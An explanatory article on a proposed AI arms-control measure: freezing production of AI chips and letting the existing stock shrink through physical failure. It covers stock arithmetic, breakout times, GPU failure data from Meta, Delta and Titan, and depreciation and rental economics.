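# Freezing AI chip production and letting existing chips wear out

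## What a production freeze with attrition would be

A production freeze with attrition is a possible form of arms control for artificial intelligence (AI). States would agree to stop making the specialized chips that run advanced AI, or to make no more than a fixed number a year. Existing chips would stay in use until they failed or their owners retired them, and few or none would be replaced. The world's computing power for AI would stop growing and then shrink, without anyone having to destroy working chips.

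The idea comes from a debate about how governments could halt or slow the development of AI that outperforms people at every mental task, which many researchers regard as a danger to human survival. Most plans for such a halt depend on inspectors checking what the chips are doing. A freeze with attrition would instead reduce the number of chips. The fewer chips a state has, the longer it would need to build a forbidden system after leaving an agreement, and the longer the other parties would have to respond.

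### AI chips and why frontier AI needs so many

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. It performs a very large number of multiplications and additions at once, while a laptop's main processor carries out more varied instructions a few at a time. Examples include Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, an H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022. An AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven.

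Very few companies can make such chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, whichever company designed them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. A production halt would therefore involve a handful of companies, which is a large part of why people consider one feasible.

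Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, needs these chips in great numbers because training takes so much arithmetic. In training, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers by running vast amounts of data through it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 16 H100s, working at half their peak speed, would take two years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). That run would be about a third the size of the one that produced DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024. By mid-2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 chips working for months, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If "months" means three,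 16 H100s would need more than 1,500 years to do the same work.

Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated deliveries, counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. This ratio comes from the makers' specifications, and the ratio in real use can differ.

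### Stock, flow and attrition

The compute stock is the total computing power of the working AI chips a state or company holds at a given time. The flow is the computing power that new chips add in a year. Attrition is the shrinking of the stock as chips fail or are retired without being replaced. The annual loss rate is the share of the stock that permanently goes out of use in a year.

Suppose a country has 1,000 identical chips, receives 400 new ones each year and loses 10 percent of its stock each year. In the first year it loses 100 chips, gains 400 and ends with 1,300. If production stops, it ends the first year with 900 chips, the second with 810 and the third with 729. The yearly loss gets smaller because fewer chips remain to be lost. A cap on production gives a different path, depending on its level:

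| New chips per year | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Level in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (no limit) | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,570 | 1,813 | 4,000 |
| 100 (cap) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 (cap) | 1,000 | 950 | 905 | 865 | 500 |
| 0 (freeze) | 1,000 | 900 | 810 | 729 | 0 |

In every row, next year's stock equals this year's stock minus losses (the stock times the loss rate) plus the year's new chips. Under a constant production cap, the stock settles at the cap divided by the loss rate, where losses equal new production. With a cap of 50 chips a year and a 10 percent loss rate, it settles at 500 chips. The 10 percent is a round number for illustration, and how long AI chips last is disputed.

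### The present stock and its growth

The five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025. The world total was probably about 22 million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents were roughly 3 percent of the global stockpile at the end of that year. Epoch AI found that the stock had tripled during 2025. Growth has since slowed a little, to 2.6-fold over one year, according to a November 2026 update to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the stock grows by that factor in 2026, it will reach about 57 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

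The computing power that new chips add each quarter is growing almost as fast. According to Epoch AI, it has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after rising roughly sixfold in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, close to a tenth of the AI computing power the world had accumulated by the end of 2025.

These totals are uncertain, with most of the intervals in the sales database spanning a factor of about two from bottom to top. The database also counts chips delivered without subtracting those retired, so it somewhat overstates the working stock. Epoch AI expects this error to be small because recent shipments are much larger than the older ones that might have gone out of service.

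Because of that growth, a freeze would begin with a young stock. When a stock multiplies by 2.6 in a year, about 62 percent of it is less than a year old at the end, and if it grew at the same rate the year before, about 85 percent is less than two years old. In the first year, the freeze's effect would come almost entirely from preventing growth. Starting from 100 units, another year of growth at the present rate would give 260, while a freeze with a 10 percent loss rate would leave 90. Attrition accounts for 10 of the 170 units of difference.

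The United States holds most of this computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone there and about 10 percent to China, counting the chips China makes itself. At those shares, the United States would have about 16 million H100-equivalents of the stock at the end of 2025, and China about 2 million.

Counting chips by owner gives a wider gap. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between the two Chinese figures. The 660,000 H100-equivalents above are the median estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by then, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts that at roughly a third of China's total. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone owned 71 percent of world AI compute in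 the same quarter, Epoch AI found. An agreement would have to specify which count it uses, because an American company's data center in a third country counts as American only when chips are counted by owner.

### Breakout time and detection time

Breakout time is how long a party that abandons an agreement needs to reach the capability the agreement forbids. Detection time is how long the other parties need to notice. Detection and response together must take less time than breakout for the others to intervene, with sanctions, sabotage or a program of their own, before the violator succeeds. Both terms are used in nuclear arms control, where breakout time usually means the time a state needs to produce enough material for one bomb.

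For AI, a rough breakout time is the work required divided by the chips available to do it. If the forbidden system takes the 25,000 chip-years worked out above, a rival that can secretly divert 100,000 chips needs three months. A leader with 7.2 times as many chips, the ratio of the American share to the Chinese share, could divert the same fraction and have 720,000 chips, enough to finish in about 13 days. If detection takes a month, the others would catch the rival two months before it finished, but the leader would finish before anyone knew it had started.

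A training run on seven times as many chips takes more than a seventh of the time, and developers also need chips for weeks of experiments beforehand. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligent system would take. These complications change the number of days, but other things being equal, the state with more chips still has the shorter breakout time.

This makes a bargain between unequal parties hard to strike. The rival has to trust a partner that could leave the agreement and win before anyone could respond, so it may prefer to stay out or to keep hidden chips as insurance. A build-down, in which stocks shrink over time, is meant to ease this problem. In the example, the leader would have to lose nearly three fifths of its chips before its breakout time reached a month. Attrition would also lengthen the rival's breakout time, but that was already long enough for the others to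 act.

Scher and Abecassis, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, write about this trade-off with their colleagues. They grant that existing chips might make breakout times too short. If governments decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, they write, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They still doubt that the extra time is worth losing every useful service the chips provide, because they think inspectors can track chips and check their use. A freeze with attrition falls between monitoring the chips and decommissioning them. It keeps the services running for years and lengthens breakout times gradually, so it offers the least protection at the beginning, when the stock of chips is largest.

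### Variants of a freeze and where they come from

In a full freeze, every party stops production and each stock shrinks at its own loss rate. A yearly production cap is milder. As the table shows, a cap equal to yearly losses keeps the stock constant indefinitely, and a lower cap shrinks it only until it levels off.

A freeze could also apply only to the leading country. The United States would stop adding chips while China continued, perhaps until their stocks reached an agreed ratio. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most American chips and could keep supplying other countries, so in practice this would be a freeze on deliveries to the United States. Inspectors would have to track each chip to its destination, which is harder than confirming that a plant has stopped production. How quickly China caught up would depend heavily on export controls. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading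 chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so China would close the gap slowly if it had only domestic chips.

Published proposals contain parts of these variants. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban large training runs and move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. Chip production would continue under monitoring, stopping only at plants whose output the coalition could not track. The two governments could also cap yearly production at a level that allows for replacing aging chips and modest expansion, which would keep the stock from shrinking. The commentary includes a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible.

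Attrition enters the draft's reasoning in one place, the rules on trade between member states. These presume approval for sales of chips but not for sales of the machines that make them, because chips typically last only a few years while a factory can produce new ones for many. The same reasoning would favor a freeze, since a stock of chips shrinks without a new supply, but the draft does not use attrition to reduce the stock.

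Itay Knaan Harpaz (2026), a software executive, goes further in *We need a hardware moratorium now* and calls for a full halt to making and selling new AI accelerators for data centers that train models. Harpaz expects existing clusters to continue their current work. The moratorium is meant to cap the size of future training runs, keep makers of freely downloadable models from catching up, and strengthen governments' position in negotiations. Harpaz concedes that existing chips might be enough for a dangerous training run, and calls the moratorium necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Attrition would reduce that risk over time, though the post does not make this argument. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also leave existing chips running, under inspection, and describes a production halt as simple to carry out because there are so few suppliers. A more drastic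 option under discussion is for governments to dismantle the supply chain and scrap both the factories and the existing chips.

No published proposal appears to rely on attrition alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds production caps in only two, the MIRI draft and a 2025 plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Its list of policies includes satellite surveillance and remote kill-switches but not letting chips wear out.

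## How often AI chips fail

How quickly a frozen stock of AI chips would shrink depends partly on how often chips physically fail. Published claims range from almost no failures in six years to every chip failing within three. Much of the disagreement arises because some figures include only chips that stopped working permanently, while others include every fault that interrupted a computation. The shortest lifespan estimates rest on one person's opinion. Only permanent failures matter for a freeze, because a chip that works again after a restart is still part of the stock.

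### Why chips fail

Nearly all the published records are about Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip. A data center GPU is a module with a processor, memory, power components and connectors on a circuit board, and any of these parts can fail.

Inside the processor, one well-understood form of wear is electromigration. The current in a chip's microscopic wires gradually pushes metal atoms along, until a gap opens in one wire or a bulge touches its neighbor. Engineers estimate how long this takes with Black's equation:

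median life = A × J^(−n) × e^(E/kT)

Here J is the current per unit of the wire's cross-sectional area, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, while A, n and E depend on the metal and the design. Because temperature appears in the exponent, small temperature differences have a large effect on a wire's lifetime. With typical values for copper, a wire at 90°C lasts about half as long as one at 80°C.

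Temperature changes also cause damage. Silicon expands less than the board beneath it, so heating and cooling strain the solder joints between them, and after enough cycles a joint cracks. AI training produces many such cycles. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training those models, describes tens of thousands of GPUs raising or lowering their power use at once, such as when they all wait for the system to save its progress. These swings can change a data center's power consumption by tens of megawatts.

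Memory faults are often less serious. A stray particle or a weak memory cell can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1. Error-correcting circuits repair a single flipped bit, but when two flip together they can only detect the error, and the program using that memory usually crashes. According to *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, recover by marking the faulty row of memory and substituting a spare row at the next reset. Operators replace GPUs that repeatedly fail to do this, for example because they have run out of spare rows. Connector faults can look like chip faults, since a loose or badly installed connector cuts a healthy GPU off from its neighbors.

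The hazard rate is the chance that a unit still working will fail in the next period. Plotted against age, it often has the shape of a bathtub. It starts high, as units with manufacturing defects fail, then stays low and fairly steady for years, and finally rises as wear accumulates. Operators catch many early failures by running new machines hard before users depend on them. Nobody has yet observed a large fleet of H100s nearing the end of their working lives, because the oldest date from 2022.

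### Meta's training records

The most widely quoted failure figure comes from Meta's training of the largest version of Llama 3 in 2024. The job ran on 16,384 H100s, and one failing GPU could force the whole job to restart. Over 54 days, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unplanned interruptions, and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 72. Software bugs, network equipment and other server parts caused most of the rest.

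The annual rate follows in two steps:

- 148 + 72 = 220 faults, and 220 ÷ 16,384 GPUs = 1.34 percent in 54 days
- 1.34 percent × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1 percent a year

In *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, an article for the technology site Tom's Hardware, Shilov published this 9 percent figure and multiplied it by three to get about 27 percent over three years. Compounded, the rate gives 25 percent, because each year's 9 percent applies only to the GPUs still working. By December 2025, AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* had attributed the figure to Meta itself, reporting that a Meta study had found "an annual failure rate of 9 percent". But Meta had counted interruptions, and some of the GPUs involved returned to service.

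Nine percent is too high as a rate of permanent loss. A reset fixes many memory errors, and a technician can reseat a connector or replace a cheap part. One faulty machine can also interrupt a job several times. In a later Meta job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers. Meta reported that only three of the Llama 3 interruptions needed significant manual work. That is weaker evidence of low permanent loss than it seems, because software can move a job off a dead GPU as easily as off one that needs a restart.

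*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes that later job, which ran on about 32,000 GPUs and had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Memory faults caused 155 of the 678 interruptions, and faulty GPU processors caused 50. If each server held eight GPUs, as is usual for H100s, those two kinds of fault together caused about 3.2 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year. Including all faults in devices attached to the servers' internal connections raises the rate to 5 per 100, but some of those devices were storage drives rather than GPUs.

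Some of this improvement on Llama 3 is real, because Meta had fixed specific causes of failure. Some may come from Meta isolating malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively, which protects the job but doesn't repair the chip. Salpekar and colleagues also put the failure rate of a 100,000-GPU job at one every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, which is nearly three times the smaller job's rate per GPU. If the mix of causes were the same, GPU and memory faults would be back at about 9 percent a year. Meta's records are therefore consistent with an annual rate of anywhere from 3 to 9 percent for interruptions from these faults, and the rate of permanent loss is lower by an unknown amount.

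### What happens after an error

Cui and colleagues studied system logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, which give some idea of how many GPU errors are fixed without replacing the chip. The logs covered 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days, a total of 11.7 million GPU-hours. One incident from November 2024 was typical. Two bits flipped in an H100's memory and a user's job crashed. The system stopped sending the machine new work, reset the GPU and replaced the faulty row of memory with a spare. The machine was accepting jobs again about 19 hours after the error. This would count as a memory fault under Meta's method, even though Delta lost no chips.

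Uncorrectable memory errors occurred about once per 8.5 million hours for each gigabyte of the H100's memory. Each H100 had 96 gigabytes, so roughly 10 percent of the GPUs would have one such error in any year. The recovery mechanisms handled 92 percent of these errors. If every remaining error had permanently disabled its GPU, 0.8 percent of the GPUs would have been lost each year.

This estimate rests on very few events. In 2.1 million GPU-hours, Delta's H100s would have had about 24 uncorrectable errors, two of which the recovery mechanisms failed to handle. The H100s also ran in gentle conditions, with liquid cooling, an average temperature of 37°C and average use of 41 percent. They had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the A100s, mainly because they have more than twice as much memory. Cui and colleagues concluded that the recovery mechanisms had not kept up with the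 growth in memory, which could be a problem for newer chips with even more memory.

Error counts can also mislead because one fault can produce a long series of errors. An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), describes a memory error that continued for 17 days during Delta's testing period. Nobody was monitoring for it, so nobody reset the GPU.

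### Titan, a fleet observed for its whole life

The fullest record of permanent GPU failures, as opposed to errors, comes from Titan, an older supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It ran 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs from late 2012 until August 2019. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that the machine had about one failure a week in its early years, fewer than the one a day its operators had projected. Failures began to climb in the second half of 2015 and peaked at 12 GPUs a day.

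The cause was a resistor on the circuit board that had no protection against sulfur, according to Wang, Oral and colleagues in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*. Silver sulfide formed on the resistor and eventually broke the circuit. This happened in idle GPUs as well as busy ones, as long as current was present, and the only fix was to replace the module. Nvidia had stopped making the K20X by then, so Oak Ridge could at first replace only some of the modules. It eventually got enough replacements, either found or newly made, to change 9,500 GPUs by July 2017.

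Converted to annual rates, the figures from Zimmer and colleagues show how much a fleet's losses can vary over its life:

| Titan's GPUs | Failures | Share failing per year |
|---|---|---|
| All 18,688, before mid-2015 | 1 a week | 0.3% |
| All 18,688, at the peak of the defect | 12 a day | 23% |
| 9,500 replacements, after the swap | 1 a day | 4% |
| 9,188 remaining originals, after the swap | 5 a day | 20% |

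The last two rows come from a simplified example that the engineers used to plan which jobs should run on which GPUs, so their figures are rough. They also count failures that stopped a job, and some of those GPUs may have recovered.

*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the lifetimes of the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016, including early replacements. Double-bit memory errors ended the lives of 3,093 GPUs, and another 1,127 failed by losing their connection to the rest of the computer. The other 15,099 had not failed when their service ended. Statisticians call such units "censored" and count them as survivors only up to the last day of observation, because nobody knows how much longer they would have lasted.

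Failures clustered around an age of 3.5 years, and a GPU's position in Titan's cabinets mattered a good deal. Cold air entered from below, and GPUs in the lower cages lasted longer than those near the top. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) reanalyzed the same sample with a neural network and also found the lowest survival in the top cage. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's own summary, *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, links failures to heavy use as well as to heat.

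The sample had 4,220 failures across 18,688 positions in nearly seven years, or a little over 3 percent a year. The rate would probably have been higher if Oak Ridge had not replaced GPUs before they failed. It used an Nvidia model that predicted failures to choose which GPUs to replace, and many of those it removed would soon have died. If all 9,500 replacements up to July 2017 counted as deaths, the rate would be about 11 percent a year. However, the processors themselves were sound. Oak Ridge discarded the modules because the faulty part was hard to repair, and an owner who could not buy new chips would have had more reason to try repairing it.

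### The shortest and longest claims

The claim that AI chips die within three years comes from an unnamed person who described themselves as a principal architect for generative AI at Alphabet, Google's parent company. This person expected GPUs in use 60 to 70 percent of the time to last one or two years, three at most. Tech Fund, a pseudonymous investor, posted the quotation on social media, and Shilov reported it but noted that Tom's Hardware could not verify the speaker's identity. Goedecke's blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces it to what looks like a transcript from a service that pays industry insiders for interviews. Goedecke points out that such experts have a reason to sound confident, and that the architect offered a guess without any failure counts.

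Other writers have since treated the guess as evidence. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, wrote that technical analyses had "converged" on a useful life of one to three years. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* cites the same unnamed architect on physical wear. The rest of the argument is about better chips making old ones uneconomic, rather than about chips failing. AFP quoted Gil Luria, a financial analyst, as saying that AI chips run so hot that they sometimes burn out, but Luria gave no rate.

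Meta's figures are hard to reconcile with a three-year limit. Even if every GPU and memory interruption in the Llama 3 run had been a permanent chip failure, three quarters of the chips would still have been working after three years, unless the failure rate rose steeply with age.

The long estimates come from Goedecke's collection, and each has a weakness. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full use, which shows that some TPUs can last that long but not how many failed earlier. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said that the company had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, so the oldest of those servers were nearly six years old. However, technicians can replace the GPUs inside a server and keep it in service, so individual A100s may have failed. An anonymous commenter on the forum Hacker News described a university cluster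 that had lost less than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years, or under 3.7 percent a year. Unlike the other two claims, this one is based on a count of failures, but nobody has checked it.

Goedecke also read approximate survival rates from Oak Ridge's published curves for Titan. In the coolest cage, over 95 percent of GPUs survived three years. After six years, over 90 percent of the best-placed GPUs in that cage and over 60 percent of the worst-placed were still working, which corresponds to annual losses of at most 1.7 and 8.2 percent.

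### Three annual loss rates

This evidence supports a low estimate of 2 percent a year for permanent physical failure, a middle estimate of 4 percent and a high estimate of 9 percent. These rates exclude chips that owners retire for other reasons.

A 2% failure rate is slightly higher than the rate among Titan's best-cooled GPUs, and Delta's record suggests that H100 memory failures alone would produce a rate below 2%. The 2% figure assumes good cooling, careful repair and no widespread defect.

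Four percent is a little above Titan's lifetime average and the university cluster's losses, and above the 3.2 percent rate at which GPU and memory faults interrupted Meta's 32,000-GPU job. The margin allows for newer chips failing more often. They draw more power and carry more memory, and none of these fleets used Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100.

An average annual failure rate of 9 percent would require every GPU and memory interruption in the Llama 3 run to have been a permanent failure, or all existing chips to run in conditions like those of Titan's worst-placed GPUs. The rate could be higher in a single bad year, since a defect like Titan's in one popular Nvidia model might destroy a fifth of those chips, but such defects would have to recur in model after model to keep the average above 9 percent.

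All three rates are constant, and the main reason to doubt them is that chips could start failing faster at some age as they wear out. Titan's coolest GPUs showed no clear sign of this in six years. They appear to have died about as often in the second three years as in the first. It is unknown whether H100s and their successors will do as well at 12 years, and the effect of a freeze lasting more than a few years would depend on this.

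## Why chips are retired, and why a freeze would keep them in use

Owners usually retire AI chips that still work, because newer chips do more computing for the same money, electricity and space. A freeze would cut off the supply of newer chips and remove most of the reason to retire old ones. The stock of chips would then shrink at close to the rate of physical failure, which is probably 2 to 9 percent a year. The familiar figure of four to six years for the life of an AI chip comes from company accounts and does not measure physical failure.

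### Where the four-to-six-year figure comes from

A company that buys a server pays for it at once but spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use the server, which is called depreciation. In the simplest method, the yearly expense is the price divided by the expected life. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives the example of $1 billion of GPU servers, for which the yearly expense is about $167 million over six years or $333 million over three. The company spends the same cash either way, but the longer life raises its reported profit by about $167 million in each of the first three years.

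The largest buyers have lengthened the assumed lives of their chips several times since 2020. The dates of these changes in the table come from SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), the news site The Stack, and the DSHR's Blog post *Depreciation* (2025), which quotes The Economist. Sean took the current figures from the companies' latest annual reports.

| Company | Changes to the assumed life of servers | Current figure |
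|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 to 4 years in 2020, 5 to 6 in 2024, some equipment back to 5 in 2025 | 6 years, or 5 for some equipment |
| Microsoft | 4 to 6 years in 2022 | 2 to 6 years |
| Alphabet | 4 to 6 years in 2023 | Generally 6 years |
| Meta | 4 to 5 years in two steps in 2022, then 5.5 in 2025 | 5 to 5.5 years |

Among smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, Nebius assumes four years, Lambda five and CoreWeave six, according to SiliconANGLE. None of the large companies reports GPUs separately from other servers. They settled on six years before they bought most of their AI chips, so that figure reflects experience with ordinary servers.

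According to its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers and network equipment in January 2025 because AI technology was developing faster. This added $1.4 billion to its depreciation that year. Amazon also took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it had decided to retire early. Meta (2025) lengthened its assumed life the same month and expected to report about $2.9 billion less depreciation. Cooper (2026) argues in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that such differences don't show that either company is wrong, because accounting rules define useful life as the time a particular company expects to use its equipment, and companies have different plans for replacing it.

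### The dispute over two or three years

Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, called the long lives a fraud in November 2025. He estimated that the biggest technology companies would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. AFP reported that both Burry and Kshirsagar considered two or three years realistic. Nvidia responded with an unusual public statement defending four to six years, citing real-world evidence and usage trends. Both Nvidia and Burry had a financial interest in the answer, since buyers will pay more for a chip that they expect to use for longer, and Burry, a short-seller, profits when share prices fall.

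The evidence on how long chips stay in use favors Nvidia. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) lists the ages at which cloud companies withdrew older Nvidia models. Google and Microsoft dropped the K80 about seven years after its launch, Microsoft dropped the V100 after eight, and Google dropped the P100 after nine. None of these models was withdrawn because the chips had stopped working. The ages are counted from each model's launch, so many individual chips had been in use for less time.

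The critics have a better case on value. Financial analyst Gil Luria told AFP that an AI chip three or four years old is worth only 10 to 15 percent of its original market value. Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a chip can be economically obsolete while still running. The lost value matters to an investor, but an arms control agreement depends on whether the owner keeps the chip running.

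### When a working chip is worth retiring

A chip is worth running as long as its output is worth more than its power, space and upkeep cost. The purchase price doesn't affect this decision, because the owner can't recover it by switching the chip off. Selling the chip recovers some money, but the buyer then runs it, so it stays in the world's stock.

DSHR's Blog applies the same rule to the specialized computers that earn bitcoin. A machine becomes obsolete when the bitcoin it earns no longer pay for its electricity, and one estimate put the time this took at about 16 months. Miners compete for a fixed reward, so every faster machine reduces the income of all the others. New AI chips have a similar effect on old ones because they lower the price of computing. They draw more power than their predecessors but use less energy per operation. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang,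 said that once the company was shipping Blackwell chips in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the generation that includes the H100.

This example applies the rule to an H100, assuming that it rents for $2.74 an hour and that customers rent it 70 percent of the time. The price comes from an index of actual transactions in mid-October 2026, when the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

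| Item | Assumption | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $2.74 rent, 70 percent of the time | 1.92 |
| Electricity | 1.5 kilowatts, including the chip's share of the server and cooling, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | −0.15 |
| Space | Rented data center | −0.63 |
| Upkeep | Staff and repairs | −0.10 |
| Surplus | | 1.04 |

The table's cost of space is Zeoli's estimate of $0.36 an hour for an A100, multiplied by 1.75 because an H100 draws 1.75 times as much power and data centers charge largely by power. The electricity and upkeep figures are round assumptions. Zeoli's own estimate of the total cost of running an H100 is lower than the table's, at about $0.40 an hour.

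On these assumptions, the chip earns about $9,100 a year more than it costs to run. The rent would have to drop by more than half, to $1.26, before the owner had a reason to switch the chip off. With everything else unchanged, the price of electricity would have to reach 79 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly eight times the assumed price, to have the same effect.

Even the A100, which dates from 2020, still earns more in rent than it costs to run. Zeoli reports that it rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029. Companies such as Meta use their chips in their own business instead of renting them out, so outsiders can't see how much those chips earn.

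### What a freeze would change

In a normal market, the H100's surplus would eventually disappear, and owners would start switching off working chips. The A100's rent has fallen by about 18 percent a year since its launch. If the H100's rent fell at that rate from $2.74, it would reach the break-even price of $1.26 in about four years, when the oldest H100s would be eight years old.

A freeze would prevent most of that decline. Customers who would have moved to newer chips would have to compete for the existing ones, and each failure would leave fewer to compete for. The owner would also have no better use for the old chip's space and power. If the rent stayed at $2.74, the H100 would be worth running until it broke or its upkeep rose by more than $1 an hour. The freeze would therefore lengthen the useful life of nearly every chip it covered, so the stock it is meant to shrink would shrink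 more slowly.

Rental prices since 2023 partially test this argument. According to Zeoli, renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. As supply grew, the price of a one-year contract fell to $1.70 an hour by October 2025. That December, Kshirsagar argued in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that rents had fallen almost to the cost of running the chips. Kshirsagar expected H100s to be uneconomic at any rent in data centers short of power once Blackwell chips were plentiful.

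H100 rents rose instead. One-year contracts had reached $2.35 an hour by March 2026. In *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 정 (2026) reported for the South Korean site iNews24 that one index stood at $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22 percent in a month. Companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newest chips were apparently turning to the H100. Nebius then raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by 17 to 21 percent from October 1, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

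The shortage may be easing, but the evidence is mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in late November, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported an index that showed H100 rents rising in the week to November 28. If rents are falling because new chips are plentiful, that would fit the argument that a freeze would keep old chips in use, since a freeze would cut off the supply of new ones.

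The test is only partial because chip production grew quickly throughout 2026. Rents rose because demand grew even faster. A freeze would hold down supply, but the same agreement might also reduce demand by banning large training runs. Most demand would probably survive such a ban, because a 2025 estimate quoted on DSHR's Blog puts inference, which means running finished models to answer users' requests, at 80 to 90 percent of AI computing. Old chips suit this work well. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites the investment research firm Alpine Macro, which argued that using more chips can often make up for not having the latest ones in inference.

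### How owners would make chips last longer

With no replacements for sale, owners would also try to slow physical failure. The simplest way is to run chips more slowly. A chip's power use is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, and a slower chip can run at a lower voltage. Reducing both by 10 percent cuts power use by about 27 percent. A chip that ran 40°C hotter than the air cooling it would then run about 29°C hotter. Its wires would last about twice as long at the lower temperature, according to Black's equation with typical values for copper, although some other part might fail first.

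Whether running chips more slowly is worthwhile depends on how long the owner expects the freeze to last. If running chips 10 percent slower halved their annual loss rate from 4 percent to 2 percent, the slowed fleet would have less computing power than an identical fleet at full speed for the first five years, and more after that. Its total output would catch up after about 11 years. An owner who expected a short freeze would therefore keep running chips at full speed. Slowing chips down also doesn't lengthen breakout time, because the owner can return them to full speed almost immediately.

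Repair would probably help sooner. Some jobs need all eight GPUs in a server. If 4 percent of the GPUs in 100 such servers fail at random, about 28 servers will have at least one dead GPU. A technician can move the working GPUs from four servers into the others to replace the dead ones, which leaves 96 complete servers. The four empty servers then provide spare fans, power supplies and network cards.

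Technicians could also strip connectors and power components from dead GPU boards. This could matter a great deal, since failures of one type of resistor in the Titan supercomputer disabled thousands of modules whose processors still worked. High-bandwidth memory is much harder to salvage because manufacturers bond it into the same package as the processor.

Owners already move aging chips to lighter work. SiliconANGLE describes a typical progression in which a chip spends its first two years training models, the next two answering users in real time, and the last two on jobs that can wait. In a freeze, no newer chips would arrive to displace healthy ones, but moving unreliable chips to lighter work would still be useful. A GPU that crashes once a week can halt a training job that runs on thousands of other GPUs. If it instead answers requests from a single server, a crash affects only a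 few users.

### What an agreement could restrict

The most important restriction would be on new GPU modules and HBM sold as spare parts. Without it, a manufacturer could keep producing chips and call them replacements. The restriction is practical because few companies make these parts. Its main drawback is that owners would lose the replacements they now get under warranty, including after a defect like Titan's. Fans, power supplies and resistors would be almost impossible to restrict because ordinary computers use them too.

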